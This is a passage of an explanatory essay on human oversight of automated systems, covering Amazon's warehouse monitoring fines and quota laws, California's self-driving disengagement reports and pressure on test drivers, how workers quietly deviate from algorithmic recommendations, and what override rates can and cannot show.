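The CNIL and the court disagreed about how much pressure the indicators put on workers. The CNIL argued that employees might have to justify any interruption, however short. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court noted that the idle-time record begins only after ten consecutive minutes and doesn't apply to legal breaks. It treated the record of shorter gaps as a check on the minutes just before and after scheduled breaks. It also found the 1.25-second alert was meant to catch storage errors and did not require anyone to work faster. If anything, the alert could discourage workers from rushing.

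According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on national court decisions of interest to the European Union, the Conseil d'État found that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required, or excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe conditions. But Amazon had kept them all for 31 days, for various purposes, without distinguishing between them. The reduced fine also covered other failures that Amazon had not contested, such as poor security for its video surveillance.

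Amazon has explained that live data lets managers move trained workers between tasks, for example from storing goods to packing them when orders peak. The CNIL accepted this use but argued that managers could assess workers with weekly figures instead. A 12-minute pause is about 0.6% of a 35-hour week, so it would barely change a weekly average, but an idle-time record would show exactly when it happened, and managers could ask the worker to explain it.

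### Secret quotas and the evidence on injuries

California's Warehouse Quotas law, passed in 2021, requires large warehouse employers to give workers written notice of any quota and of the discipline for missing it. It also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the bathroom. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

In May 2024 California's labor commissioner cited Amazon for not giving workers the required written notice of their quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles, and imposed penalties of $5,901,700 (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas*, 2024). The penalty was $100 for each of 46,697 violations at one warehouse and 12,320 at the other (404 Media, *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse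 Violations*). Nearly 3,000 workers were involved (KQED, *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*).

Amazon said it has no fixed quotas (Fortune, 2024) and appealed. The appeal was awaiting a hearing when KQED covered the case, so the citations were still the commissioner's allegations. Workers still described a pace they had to keep up with. One told CalMatters (2024) that missing the rate led to "a write-up, or a verbal coaching." In the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon warehouses in Inland Empire are fined $6 million* (2024), Veronica Kern, who had worked for Amazon for seven years, described managers publicly scolding people they considered too slow.

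Amazon told the commissioner that it compared workers with their peers instead of setting quotas. The commissioner's office answered that a required speed is a quota if workers face discipline for missing it. A comparison with peers can put more pressure on workers than a fixed number. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest 10 of its 200 workers each week. If everybody works 10% faster, it still warns 10 people, and a pace that avoided a warning last week may now earn one. A worker can't work out in advance how much time she can spend on a careful lift, as she could under a fixed quota.

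Whether Amazon's pace causes injuries is disputed. Washington state's labor department cited the company for productivity targets that it believed put workers at risk, and Amazon appealed. After a yearlong hearing, a judge dismissed the case in July 2024 for lack of evidence, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The article relied on Amazon's account because the state had not yet made the ruling public.

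Five months later, the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee published *The "Injury-Productivity Trap,"* which draws on Amazon's research. An internal team had found a link between the pace of work and injuries and recommended easing discipline for slow work. According to the Senate staff, Amazon's leaders did not adopt the proposal. Amazon rejected the report and said that a later internal review had found the team's analysis unsound.

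The fastest jobs may also involve heavier or more repetitive lifting, which could explain a link between pace and injuries. Amazon could test the effect of discipline more directly by suspending productivity warnings in randomly chosen warehouses without changing the work. If workers there slowed down and had fewer injuries, the warnings had been stopping them from protecting themselves. Amazon would also have to check that injured workers were equally willing to report their injuries in warehouses with and without warnings.

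## Disengagement rates and the test driver's decision to intervene

A test driver sits behind the wheel of an autonomous car and is paid to take over from the software if she thinks it is about to make a mistake. From 2014, California required companies to report many of these takeovers, and journalists used the figures to judge which company was ahead. Fewer takeovers made a company look more advanced, so companies had a reason to discourage the takeovers they had hired drivers to make.

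### What California asked companies to report

A *disengagement* occurs when a test vehicle stops driving autonomously because the system fails or the test driver takes over. California's legal definition was narrower. Under section 227.50 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, companies had to report a deactivation only if the technology failed or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take "immediate manual control."

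Companies with testing permits filed disengagement reports once a year. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists what they could leave out: simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and driver-assistance systems below Level 3, the level on the industry's scale at which software can do all the driving under certain conditions. They could also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a commercial service.

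Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* describes a takeover that Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, left out of its annual report. In November 2017, somebody in San Francisco wrote on Twitter that a Cruise car named Pickle had run a red light. Cruise told Jalopnik that the light had turned red while the car was driving over the crosswalk, and that the test driver took over and drove on to avoid blocking it. Cruise omitted the event on the grounds that the system had not failed and there was no immediate safety need.

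Cruise's reading is defensible, since a car on a crosswalk may only be a nuisance. But pedestrians may have to step into traffic to get around it, which is a safety problem. The legal definition didn't settle the question, and without the tweet, nobody outside Cruise would have known the question existed.

Jalopnik also cites an unnamed person involved in Cruise's testing, who said one car would normally have four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours. Cruise had reported only six "qualifying" disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles of driving in San Francisco in November 2016, and declined to explain what "qualifying" meant. Other companies' criteria varied. Nissan didn't count disengagements at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia did.

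### How a public ranking penalizes caution

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, and Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal. Both companies dismissed the measure even though it made them look good. Waymo said the measure did not provide "relevant insights" into its software or distinguish that software from its rivals'. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous transportation, thought some of the objections were valid but others disingenuous, because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

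Waymo's later figures support the companies' objection. The table draws on Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Bigelow's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (2018), Claims Journal, Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*.

| Reporting year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
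|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | 0.20 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 0.18 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 0.076 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 0.033 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 0.052 |

Taken at face value, Waymo's disengagement rates imply that its cars needed help 56% more often in 2025 than in 2020, although by 2025 the company was running a large commercial service without drivers. But test conditions had changed between those years. The technology writer Brad Templeton noted in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that Waymo attributed a sharp drop in its miles per disengagement to a new vehicle platform. He thought that a shift in testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco's more complicated streets might also have contributed.

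The disengagement rate also depends on how cautious the drivers are. Suppose a company's cars cover 10,000 test miles and its drivers take over 5 times, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 miles. The company then tells them to take over whenever they have any doubt, and over the next 10,000 miles they make the same 5 takeovers plus 10 precautionary ones. The rate triples to 1.5. If one of the extra takeovers prevents a crash, the testing has become safer, but a reader of the annual report would think the software had become much worse.

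In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that the disengagement rate penalizes companies that tell drivers to be extra quick to disengage, so companies in a competitive market face pressure to let borderline cases go. He gives the hypothetical example of a test car about to run a red light late at night. The driver has heard that the numbers need to look good, sees no other traffic and lets the car go through.

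This pressure adds to c, the burden of every override in the threshold formula. Suppose a needless takeover puts a burden of 1 on the driver, and a crash she fails to prevent puts a burden of 99 on her. Without pressure, she takes over once she sees a 1% chance of a crash. If every reported takeover adds a burden of 4, perhaps because her supervisor asks about it, she waits until the chance reaches 5%. In 100 situations with a 3% risk each, she now leaves the software in control, and about three end in a crash.

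A test driver who intervenes too late could be hurt in the crash, so she has more to lose from waiting than a naviHealth coordinator has from sending a patient home too early. Pressure not to intervene is therefore most likely to affect her in situations that look a little wrong but usually end well.

Koopman also points out that a company can lower its disengagement rate by choosing easy roads. Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs 0.1 takeovers per 1,000 miles on quiet roads and 1 per 1,000 miles downtown. If one company tests only on quiet roads and the other only downtown, the first will have a rate one-tenth as high.

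| | Quiet miles | Downtown miles | Expected takeovers | Takeovers per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Company B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9.1 | 0.91 |

Company B appears almost five times worse, although it is probably learning more from its tests. Its disengagement rate would also rise in the week it first tested in the rain.

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving team before becoming chief executive of Aurora, another self-driving company, told Claims Journal that drivers who know disengagements are counted may hesitate to switch on the autonomous system at all. If a driver steers through a difficult junction herself, she has no system to disengage, and the disengagement rate excludes those miles because it covers only autonomous driving.

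### The case for collecting the data

The DMV never endorsed the ranking. It says the reports were meant to give insight into each company's testing and were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies." The reports have other uses that don't require companies to count disengagements in exactly the same way. In 2018 the DMV used them to ask eight companies for more detail about their disengagements, and Waymo admitted that one of its cars had failed to detect a sign prohibiting right turns on red, according to The Drive. The U.S. Department of Transportation study *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the reports to draw up an initial classification of what causes disengagements.

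Consumer groups valued the reports because the public had little other information about the tests. John Simpson of the nonprofit Consumer Watchdog told Bigelow that only California's rules let the public find out what was happening "when companies use public roads as their private laboratories." Crashes are a better measure of safety, but they are too rare to be of much use in judging a small test program. According to a RAND Corporation report cited by Consumer Watchdog, it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate that autonomous cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. Disengagements can be frequent enough to show a pattern in far fewer miles. The self-driving company Nuro had 244 in 157,561 test miles in California in 2025.

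Consumer Watchdog used these figures to compare companies, which the DMV warns against. It contrasted Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement with 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Amazon's Zoox, and argued that Uber, whose ballot measure the group is campaigning against, should not put Nuro's technology on the road. By the same reasoning, Zoox's cars would be three times as good as Waymo's, which few people would conclude from 20 disengagements. The group's comparison of Nuro's rate with the company's own average a year earlier, 2,044 miles per disengagement, is more useful. A decline that steep is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed, even if the answer is harder routes or more cautious drivers.

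Crash reports can show that a disengagement rate is misleading. In the last three months of the 2017 reporting year, Cruise averaged one disengagement every 5,224 miles, close to Waymo's average for the whole year. But Bigelow calculated that Cruise's cars were in a crash once every 6,270 miles that year and Waymo's once every 88,136. In both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. Cruise attributed its crashes at least partly to San Francisco's traffic, and the totals don't show who was at fault. Still, a reader who saw only the disengagement rates could have thought the two companies' testing was about equally safe.

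### Evidence of pressure on test drivers

Koopman, Templeton and Urmson describe an incentive, but none of them identifies a company that told its drivers to intervene later to improve its published rate. Koopman says he isn't accusing companies of doing this on purpose. Leaving Pickle's takeover out of a report isn't evidence of such an instruction either, because Cruise's driver did intervene.

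Researchers could look for an effect by comparing takeovers by the same company's test drivers in California and in Arizona, which did not require disengagement reports. If the California drivers let cars get closer to an obstacle before taking over than the Arizona drivers did in similar situations, the public ranking might be the reason. The companies have the sensor records for this comparison, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

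California's disengagement reports are little help in judging Uber's program before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Harris reports that Uber had abandoned a San Francisco pilot rather than apply for a testing permit, and moved its tests to Arizona and Pennsylvania. Neither state required companies to report disengagements, so Uber's drivers there faced no pressure from a published state ranking, though the company could still have pressured them for other reasons.

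The most specific accounts of drivers being discouraged from intervening concern Tesla. The Drive describes a Tesla program called Project Rodeo, in which test drivers let cars run red lights, ignore stop signs and cross double yellow lines on public roads. When drivers took over because they were uncomfortable, supervisors would tell them they had done so too soon. The drivers felt they had to let risky situations continue in order to keep their jobs. John Bernal, a former Tesla test driver and data analyst, said he was trained to wait "until the wheels touched the white line" before he could brake hard. He also said nobody told him to break the law deliberately, though he thought this was strongly implied.

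These are workers' accounts, not official findings. If they are accurate, they show pressure against overriding the software, but a public ranking is an unlikely cause because Tesla hardly appeared in California's disengagement reports. For 2019 it reported a single 12-mile autonomous trip with no disengagements, and it classifies the system it sells to customers as driver assistance, which the reporting rule didn't cover.

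The drivers' accounts suggest that Tesla wanted data on how the software handled difficult situations. When a driver takes over early, engineers don't see what the car would have done next, so they have a reason to want the driver to wait. But waiting also puts other people on the road at risk, and they haven't agreed to it.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Simulation gives engineers some information about what would have happened if the test driver had not intervened, without putting anyone in danger. The driver takes over whenever she likes, and the company later reconstructs the scene on a computer and lets the software keep driving. The company can treat the takeover as a precaution if the simulated car stops in time, but if the car hits something, the engineers have found a fault.

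Harris writes that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but that the company reported only the cases in which simulation indicated that the car would have done something unsafe. In 2016 it reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles. It calculated that in nine of them the car would have hit an obstacle or another road user if the driver had done nothing, compared with 13 the year before.

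| What Waymo could have counted in 2016 | Number | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| All takeovers, if there were 5,000 (assumed) | 5,000 | 7.9 |
| Takeovers that it reported | 124 | 0.20 |
| Takeovers that would have ended in contact | 9 | 0.014 |

The same driving could therefore produce rates that differ by a factor of more than 500, so comparing rates between companies is nearly meaningless unless the companies use the same filter.

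The filter protects cautious drivers because the company has less reason to discourage needless takeovers that never reach the public figures. A driver would still feel pressure if her supervisor counted the takeovers that turned out to be unnecessary, but the state's report would no longer be the cause.

Koopman objects that a company could set the filter too loosely, for example by reporting a takeover only if the simulated car hits something. Leaving out a takeover near a pedestrian seems fair if the car would have missed him by 10 or 20 feet. But the company could also leave it out if the car would have missed him by an inch, which any sensible engineer would want to know about.

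A simulation also has to assume what other people would have done. If ten takeovers each involved a pedestrian with a 10% chance of stepping into the car's path, a simulation in which each pedestrian does the most likely thing would show no collisions, although on average one of the ten would have been hit. Running each scene many times with different pedestrian behavior would reveal the risk, but only if the company's model of pedestrians is realistic. Simulation also can't correct for a driver who waits too long, because if she lets the car run a red light at an empty intersection, there is no takeover to simulate.

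Templeton suggested sorting disengagements by what the simulation shows. His categories are dangerous driving that would have led to contact, dangerous driving that would only have broken a traffic rule, excessive caution, misplaced worry by the driver, and routine breaks. He conceded that without audits it would be hard to ensure that everybody measured the same way.

*California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) argued that the state should measure the safety of the testing and leave the quality of the prototypes to the companies. Koopman also wanted California to stop requiring the reports and to encourage measures of road-testing safety, such as crash counts.

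### California's new rules

On April 28, 2026, California approved regulations that replace annual disengagement reports with monthly reports on system failures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the regulations, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the text. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect, or August 26 if they took effect on the day of approval.

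Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations." They can therefore no longer leave a malfunction out of their reports just because the simulated car didn't crash, though they can still use replay for engineering.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports, and the DMV agreed with its objections. But the department describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode," which is broader than the legal definition, which was limited to failures and immediate safety needs. Cruise could leave out Pickle's takeover because of that limit.

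The new rule should make it easier for a driver to be cautious, since a takeover when nothing has malfunctioned no longer counts. But the company still has to decide what a malfunction is. If the software detects a cyclist but misjudges her speed and the driver brakes, the company might call this a poor prediction by a working system and not report it. The DMV could disagree, since the definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited," but it would first have to learn of the event. If the driver doesn't intervene, the company still has nothing to report under this rule.

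Another new reporting requirement could encourage drivers to intervene earlier. During tests, companies must report when the software brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 miles per hour. A driver may avoid a report by taking over before the software brakes that hard. The rule applies only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher, which excludes many city streets with pedestrians.

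### Measures for cars without a driver

A driverless car has nobody behind the wheel to take over, and companies did not have to report disengagements from commercial service. As Waymo moved cars from testing to deployment, the old disengagement reports covered less of its driving. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* suggests that this is probably why reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The DMV's total for the following year was again more than 9 million.

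Regulators and companies now rely mostly on crash data. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers do. The article also reports that some safety advocates object that the data are incomplete. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles Waymo's filings with California's utilities commission, gives a 2025 rate of 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips but notes that companies redact much of the information on severe injuries and deaths.

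Crash counts depend on what a company reports, but not on when a test driver chooses to intervene. The Frisc found that Waymo had told the DMV about a car that hit a raccoon with a human at the wheel, but had filed no report about a car that hit a dog, whose owners later had it put down.

California's new rules add other measures for driverless cars. Companies must report when a car gets stuck, including how long it stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railroad tracks. Police can issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can act without waiting for a rate to change. In November 2026, it banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026).

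Disengagement rates are still available for Tesla's driver-assistance system, which still has a customer behind the wheel. Fortune (2025) describes a website where volunteers log problems as they drive. They recorded a critical disengagement about every 340 miles, or 2.9 per 1,000 miles. These drivers have no employer to please, but they choose their own routes and what to log.

A remote assistant can still advise a driverless car in a situation it can't manage, but none of the measures in the DMV's announcement counts how often this happens. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that Dave Cortese, a state senator, has proposed limiting how many cars one remote operator can monitor. Without a limit, a company could give an operator so many cars that she has no time to question what any of them is doing.

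## How workers deviate without recording an override

Office workers can often depart from an algorithm without leaving any sign that they disagreed, whereas a test driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car leaves a trace in its data, even if her company never reports it. The workers can ignore the software, change the information they enter, put off the decision or let a colleague make it. They can also accept a recommendation they think is wrong, as some of Allegheny County's hotline staff did.

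*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and how workers resist. Some of that resistance is collective and public, like the DoorDash drivers' refusals, but much of it consists of small individual acts that a manager may never notice.

### Judges who ignored a risk tool

In July 2020 Pennsylvania's courts began using software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. It adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, giving 5 points to a defendant under 21 and none to one over 49. The judge never sees the total. If it indicates low or high risk, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information," a suggestion to order a background report. Otherwise the form shows "NA."

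For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges from five counties about the tool. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case when it had affected whether they ordered a report. Some judges already ordered reports for every trial case and others almost never did, and none of them wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful. Many knew little about the tool, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used it.

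Distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this well. Four of the judges strongly supported other risk tools, but only one of the four regularly looked at this one. Nine judges mentioned that judges don't like being told what to do, though none thought this applied to them. Pruss puts more weight on the tool's history. After years of objections from the public and probation officers, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial features, including the display of risk scores. After that, the tool only offered advice on a question that most judges had already settled for themselves.

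Most of the 86 judges Pruss contacted did not take part, and those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues. Pruss also contributes to campaigns against this kind of technology. But the commission's own figures support the finding, because judges ordered reports about as often after the tool was introduced as before.

A log of recommendations and decisions would have given a misleading picture of these judges. Suppose the form suggests a report in 60 of 100 trial cases, and two judges never read the form. If one orders a report in every case and the other never does, the first will match all 60 suggestions and appear obedient, while the second will match none and appear defiant.

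Judges could safely ignore the Pennsylvania tool because nobody was using it to monitor them, so their behavior should not be treated as a reaction to pressure.

### Police officers under closer supervision

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) compare a large urban police department, where one of them did fieldwork, with a midsized criminal court, where the other did. Lawyers and judges at the court could ignore the risk tools without consequences, while police officers were under more direct pressure to use theirs. Brayne and Christin link this difference to the police department's stricter hierarchy and closer oversight.

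In both places, people feared that the software would devalue their experience and help managers watch them. They responded with what Brayne and Christin call foot-dragging and data obfuscation. In Christin's earlier research, foot-dragging meant ignoring risk scores in daily work. Data obfuscation means making records less informative by blocking data collection or by producing more data.

The Intercept (2021) describes a police officer Brayne rode with who was working from a printed list of places where PredPol, a crime prediction program, expected crimes. When he reached a new location, he typed in the address instead of letting the car's tracker register it, and explained that the police union opposed tracking. The account doesn't suggest that he typed a false address, but supervisors checking whether he had spent his shift in the predicted areas would have had to rely on what he entered.

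The more ordinary explanation for the printout was that the laptops in the cars struggled to load even a web browser. An outsider who saw only that an officer hadn't opened the software could easily have mistaken that for a protest.

### Changing the inputs

Workers who enter an algorithm's data can change it to get the recommendation they want. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares journalists with legal professionals and lists "gaming" among the ways both groups limited the influence of algorithms on their work. According to Kellogg and colleagues, they did this by manipulating the variables they entered until the system produced the score they wanted.

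Christin's evidence came from long fieldwork rather than a count of altered records. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York, gathered information on four criminal courts in the United States and France, and interviewed judges, defense attorneys and probation officers, among others. Such fieldwork is a good way to discover practices that people hide from their managers, but it can't show how common those practices are.

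Other workers change a setting so that the unwanted recommendation never appears. Kellogg and colleagues describe Airbnb hosts who preferred long stays but had found that the platform could penalize them for declining short ones. The hosts set filters that screened out short-term guests so that they would not have to decline them.

Partial changes can be just as hard to see. In a study by Valentine and Hinds that the review cites, fashion buyers adapted an algorithm's recommendations to fit their own experience. If the software suggests 100 coats and a buyer orders 80, a system that counts only outright rejections will record the order as an acceptance.

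### One altered answer

In a hypothetical home-care program, a clerk asks each applicant a list of questions, and software converts the answers into points. The software recommends care for anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant gets 3 points if she always needs help with cooking, 1 if she sometimes does, and none otherwise.

One applicant has 8 points. She sometimes needs help with cooking, and her daughter, who usually helps, is about to move abroad, but the form has no question about that. To approve care openly, the clerk would have to write a justification and wait for a supervisor. Instead, the clerk changes "sometimes" to "always", which raises the score to 10. The software then recommends care and the clerk accepts, so the log shows a decision that matches the recommendation and no override.

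Suppose the office handles 1,000 applications and its clerks disagree with 100 of the original recommendations. They override 10 openly, change an answer in 40 cases and reluctantly accept the other 50. The recorded override rate is 1%, but in 5% of cases the decision differs from what the software would have recommended on the true answers. A manager who reads the log would attribute 40 approvals to the software that the clerks had decided on themselves.

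The altered answers also affect anyone who uses the data to improve the software. Suppose a nurse later visits every applicant to find out who needed care, and the developers adjust the points to match her findings. The table shows what share of each group needed care, depending on whether the clerks were right about the 40 people they helped.

| Recorded answer about cooking | Clerks alter nothing | Clerks alter 40 answers and all 40 people needed care | Clerks alter 40 answers and none of the 40 needed care |
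|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes needs help | 90 of 300 (30%) | 50 of 260 (19%) | 90 of 260 (35%) |
| Always needs help | 160 of 200 (80%) | 200 of 240 (83%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |

If the clerks were right, they have moved 40 people with real needs out of the "sometimes" group. The people left in it seem to need less, so the developers may reduce the points for that answer. The next applicant whose daughter moves away will then get an even lower score and depend more on having a clerk who is willing to change it. The developers will also have no reason to add the question about relatives that the form lacked.

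If the clerks entered "always" wrongly, perhaps to favor people they liked, the answer becomes a weaker sign of need. The developers may then cut the points for it, and people who truly can't cook for themselves will get lower scores than they should.

Keeping every version of an answer would help the office notice changes, although a clerk who knows the scoring can enter "always" the first time. A change is also weak evidence of manipulation, because applicants sometimes understate their difficulties out of pride and may answer more accurately in a second conversation. The office would have better reason to investigate if unusually many applicants had exactly 10 points and unusually few had 8 or 9.

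### Why a stricter override rule can backfire

The threshold formula helps explain why a worker would alter an answer even though she can override. In the earlier example, with penalties of 10 for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong acceptance, and a paperwork burden of 1, she overrides only if she is more than 92% sure the algorithm is wrong.

If she alters an answer, the log will show that she followed the software. A mistake will therefore cost her only La, or 2. Let g be the burden of altering the answer, including the risk that someone finds out. Altering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × La + g, compared with p × La for accepting the original recommendation. She does better by altering the answer if

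p > (La + g) / (2 × La).

If g is 0.5, the clerk will alter the answer once she is more than 62.5% sure. An employer might have made overrides difficult so that staff would use them only when they were nearly certain. In this example, the clerk never overrides openly because altering the answer is always better for her, and she departs from the software when she is much less certain than the employer intended.

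Checks on the data would reduce the clerk's temptation to alter answers. If they raised g to 1.5, she would have to be 87.5% sure before altering one, and at 2 she would never do it. Allegheny County also raised g through secrecy about its scoring tool. But preventing alterations without making honest overrides easier would leave the clerk accepting recommendations she believes are wrong.

The formula treats falsifying a record as one more drawback, but many clerks would refuse to do it for any client, and others would do it only to prevent serious harm.

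### Handing the decision to someone else

Brayne and Christin argue that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organization instead of removing it. Pruss unexpectedly found some support for this in Pennsylvania. In counties where background reports include a second, more detailed risk assessment, judges said probation officers have enormous freedom in preparing the reports. In one county, the officer who writes the report also recommends a specific sentence. A judge who follows that recommendation may appear to be relying on a risk assessment when she is mostly relying on the officer.

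Kellogg and colleagues describe a similar shift in a police organization that Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman studied. Managers wanted a group of "intelligence officers" to bring police work into line with an algorithm's predictions, but they began to direct patrols according to their own largely subjective interpretations. Officers on the street could therefore follow their instructions exactly and unknowingly depart from the algorithm.

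A worker may have good reasons to hand a case to a colleague, such as the colleague's greater expertise. But a file that records only the final decision and who signed it won't show who exercised the judgment.

Workers can also avoid open disagreement by waiting. According to naviHealth, its care coordinators scheduled their own reviews. A coordinator who thought a patient needed a few more days could in principle have postponed the next review without telling anyone that she doubted the predicted discharge date. The extra days would still have counted in her figures for the 1% target.

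Delay can also harm the defendant it is meant to protect. In Pennsylvania, a background report can take 60 days or longer. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for weeks "because some computer program said so." Ignoring the software was faster and arguably kinder, at least for low-risk defendants facing short sentences.

### Protection from a bad tool, or cover for bias

Human discretion can correct an algorithm's faults. Pruss cites research on a Pennsylvania child-neglect algorithm that would have caused a larger gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. Call screeners narrowed the gap by looking at each family's circumstances as a whole and adjusting for the tool's limitations. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it. Judges prevented some of that harm by departing from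 the tool's recommendations.

Discretion helped some defendants in Virginia, but the same judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. In Kentucky, judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and the racial gap in pretrial release grew.

Developers can build bias into policing algorithms when they treat the results of biased human decisions as facts. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined thirteen jurisdictions that used or developed predictive policing tools while under investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They found that in Chicago, data shaped by such practices went directly into the city's predictive system. Life & Letters (2020) reports that Brayne compares policing algorithms to a Trojan horse because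 they can bring in bias under the appearance of impartial mathematics.

A benefits clerk may change an answer to help a client, and if the official route for overriding a score is slow or closed, this may be the client's only protection. But it helps only clients whose clerks are willing to bend the rules, and the faulty scoring stays in place for everyone else.

Changing a score instead of recording an override also conceals favoritism. Researchers could detect the unequal treatment in Virginia because they could compare defendants with the same score. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants to the home-care program each have a true score of 8, and clerks raise the scores of 30 white applicants and 10 Black applicants to 10. An auditor who compares people with the same recorded score will find no discrimination, because everyone with 10 points got care and everyone with 8 was refused.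 If the clerks had recorded overrides instead, the auditor would have found 30 for white applicants and 10 for Black applicants, and could have asked the clerks to explain the difference.

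## What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate doesn't count clerks who disagree with the algorithm but alter an answer to get the score they want. Even if staff record every departure from the algorithm, the rate depends on both how often they disagree with it and how freely they act on that disagreement. A low rate can therefore occur because the algorithm is accurate, because staff are afraid to override it, or because they don't read the files.

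### Three explanations for a 2% rate

The recorded override rate, R, can be written as

R = D × A.

The override rate R equals D × A, where D is the share of recommendations the worker privately disagrees with and A is the share of those disagreements she records as overrides. If R is 2%, she may disagree with 2% of recommendations and override all of them, or disagree with 20% and override only one in ten. The software's log would look the same in both cases, although in the second she has kept nine out of ten disagreements to herself.

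The reviewer may also be leaving files unread. If she examines a share E of her cases and disagrees with a share d of those, she disagrees with a share D = E × d of all her cases, assuming she has no opinion about a case she hasn't read. If she opens one file in ten, disagrees with 20% of the decisions in those files and overrides whenever she disagrees, her override rate is also 2%. A reviewer who never opens a file would normally override nothing, but she could reach 2% by overriding one decision in 50 at random to look diligent.

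| Reviewer | Cases examined | Disagrees with, of those examined | Disagreements acted on | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to disagree | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Under pressure | 100% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Reads few files | 10% | 20% | 100% | 2% |
| Reads no files, rejects some at random | 0% | n/a | n/a | 2% |

The formula is accurate only if every override reflects a real disagreement and staff never depart from the algorithm without recording it. In the home-care example, A was only 10%, but that figure left out the clerks who acted on their disagreement by altering answers.

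The employer also has to define what counts as an override. If software recommends 30 days of care and a nurse approves 29, one system may log an override and another an acceptance. A risk score of 11 out of 20 may come without a recommendation, in which case there is nothing to override.

If these assumptions hold, staff disagree with at least as many recommendations as they override. A 2% override rate then shows only that they disagree with between 2% and 100% of recommendations.

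The European Union document on human oversight cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The document notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers used their own judgment. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar position in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat the decisions as fully automated. On this view, a high agreement rate justifies asking for more evidence but doesn't prove that reviewers failed to check.

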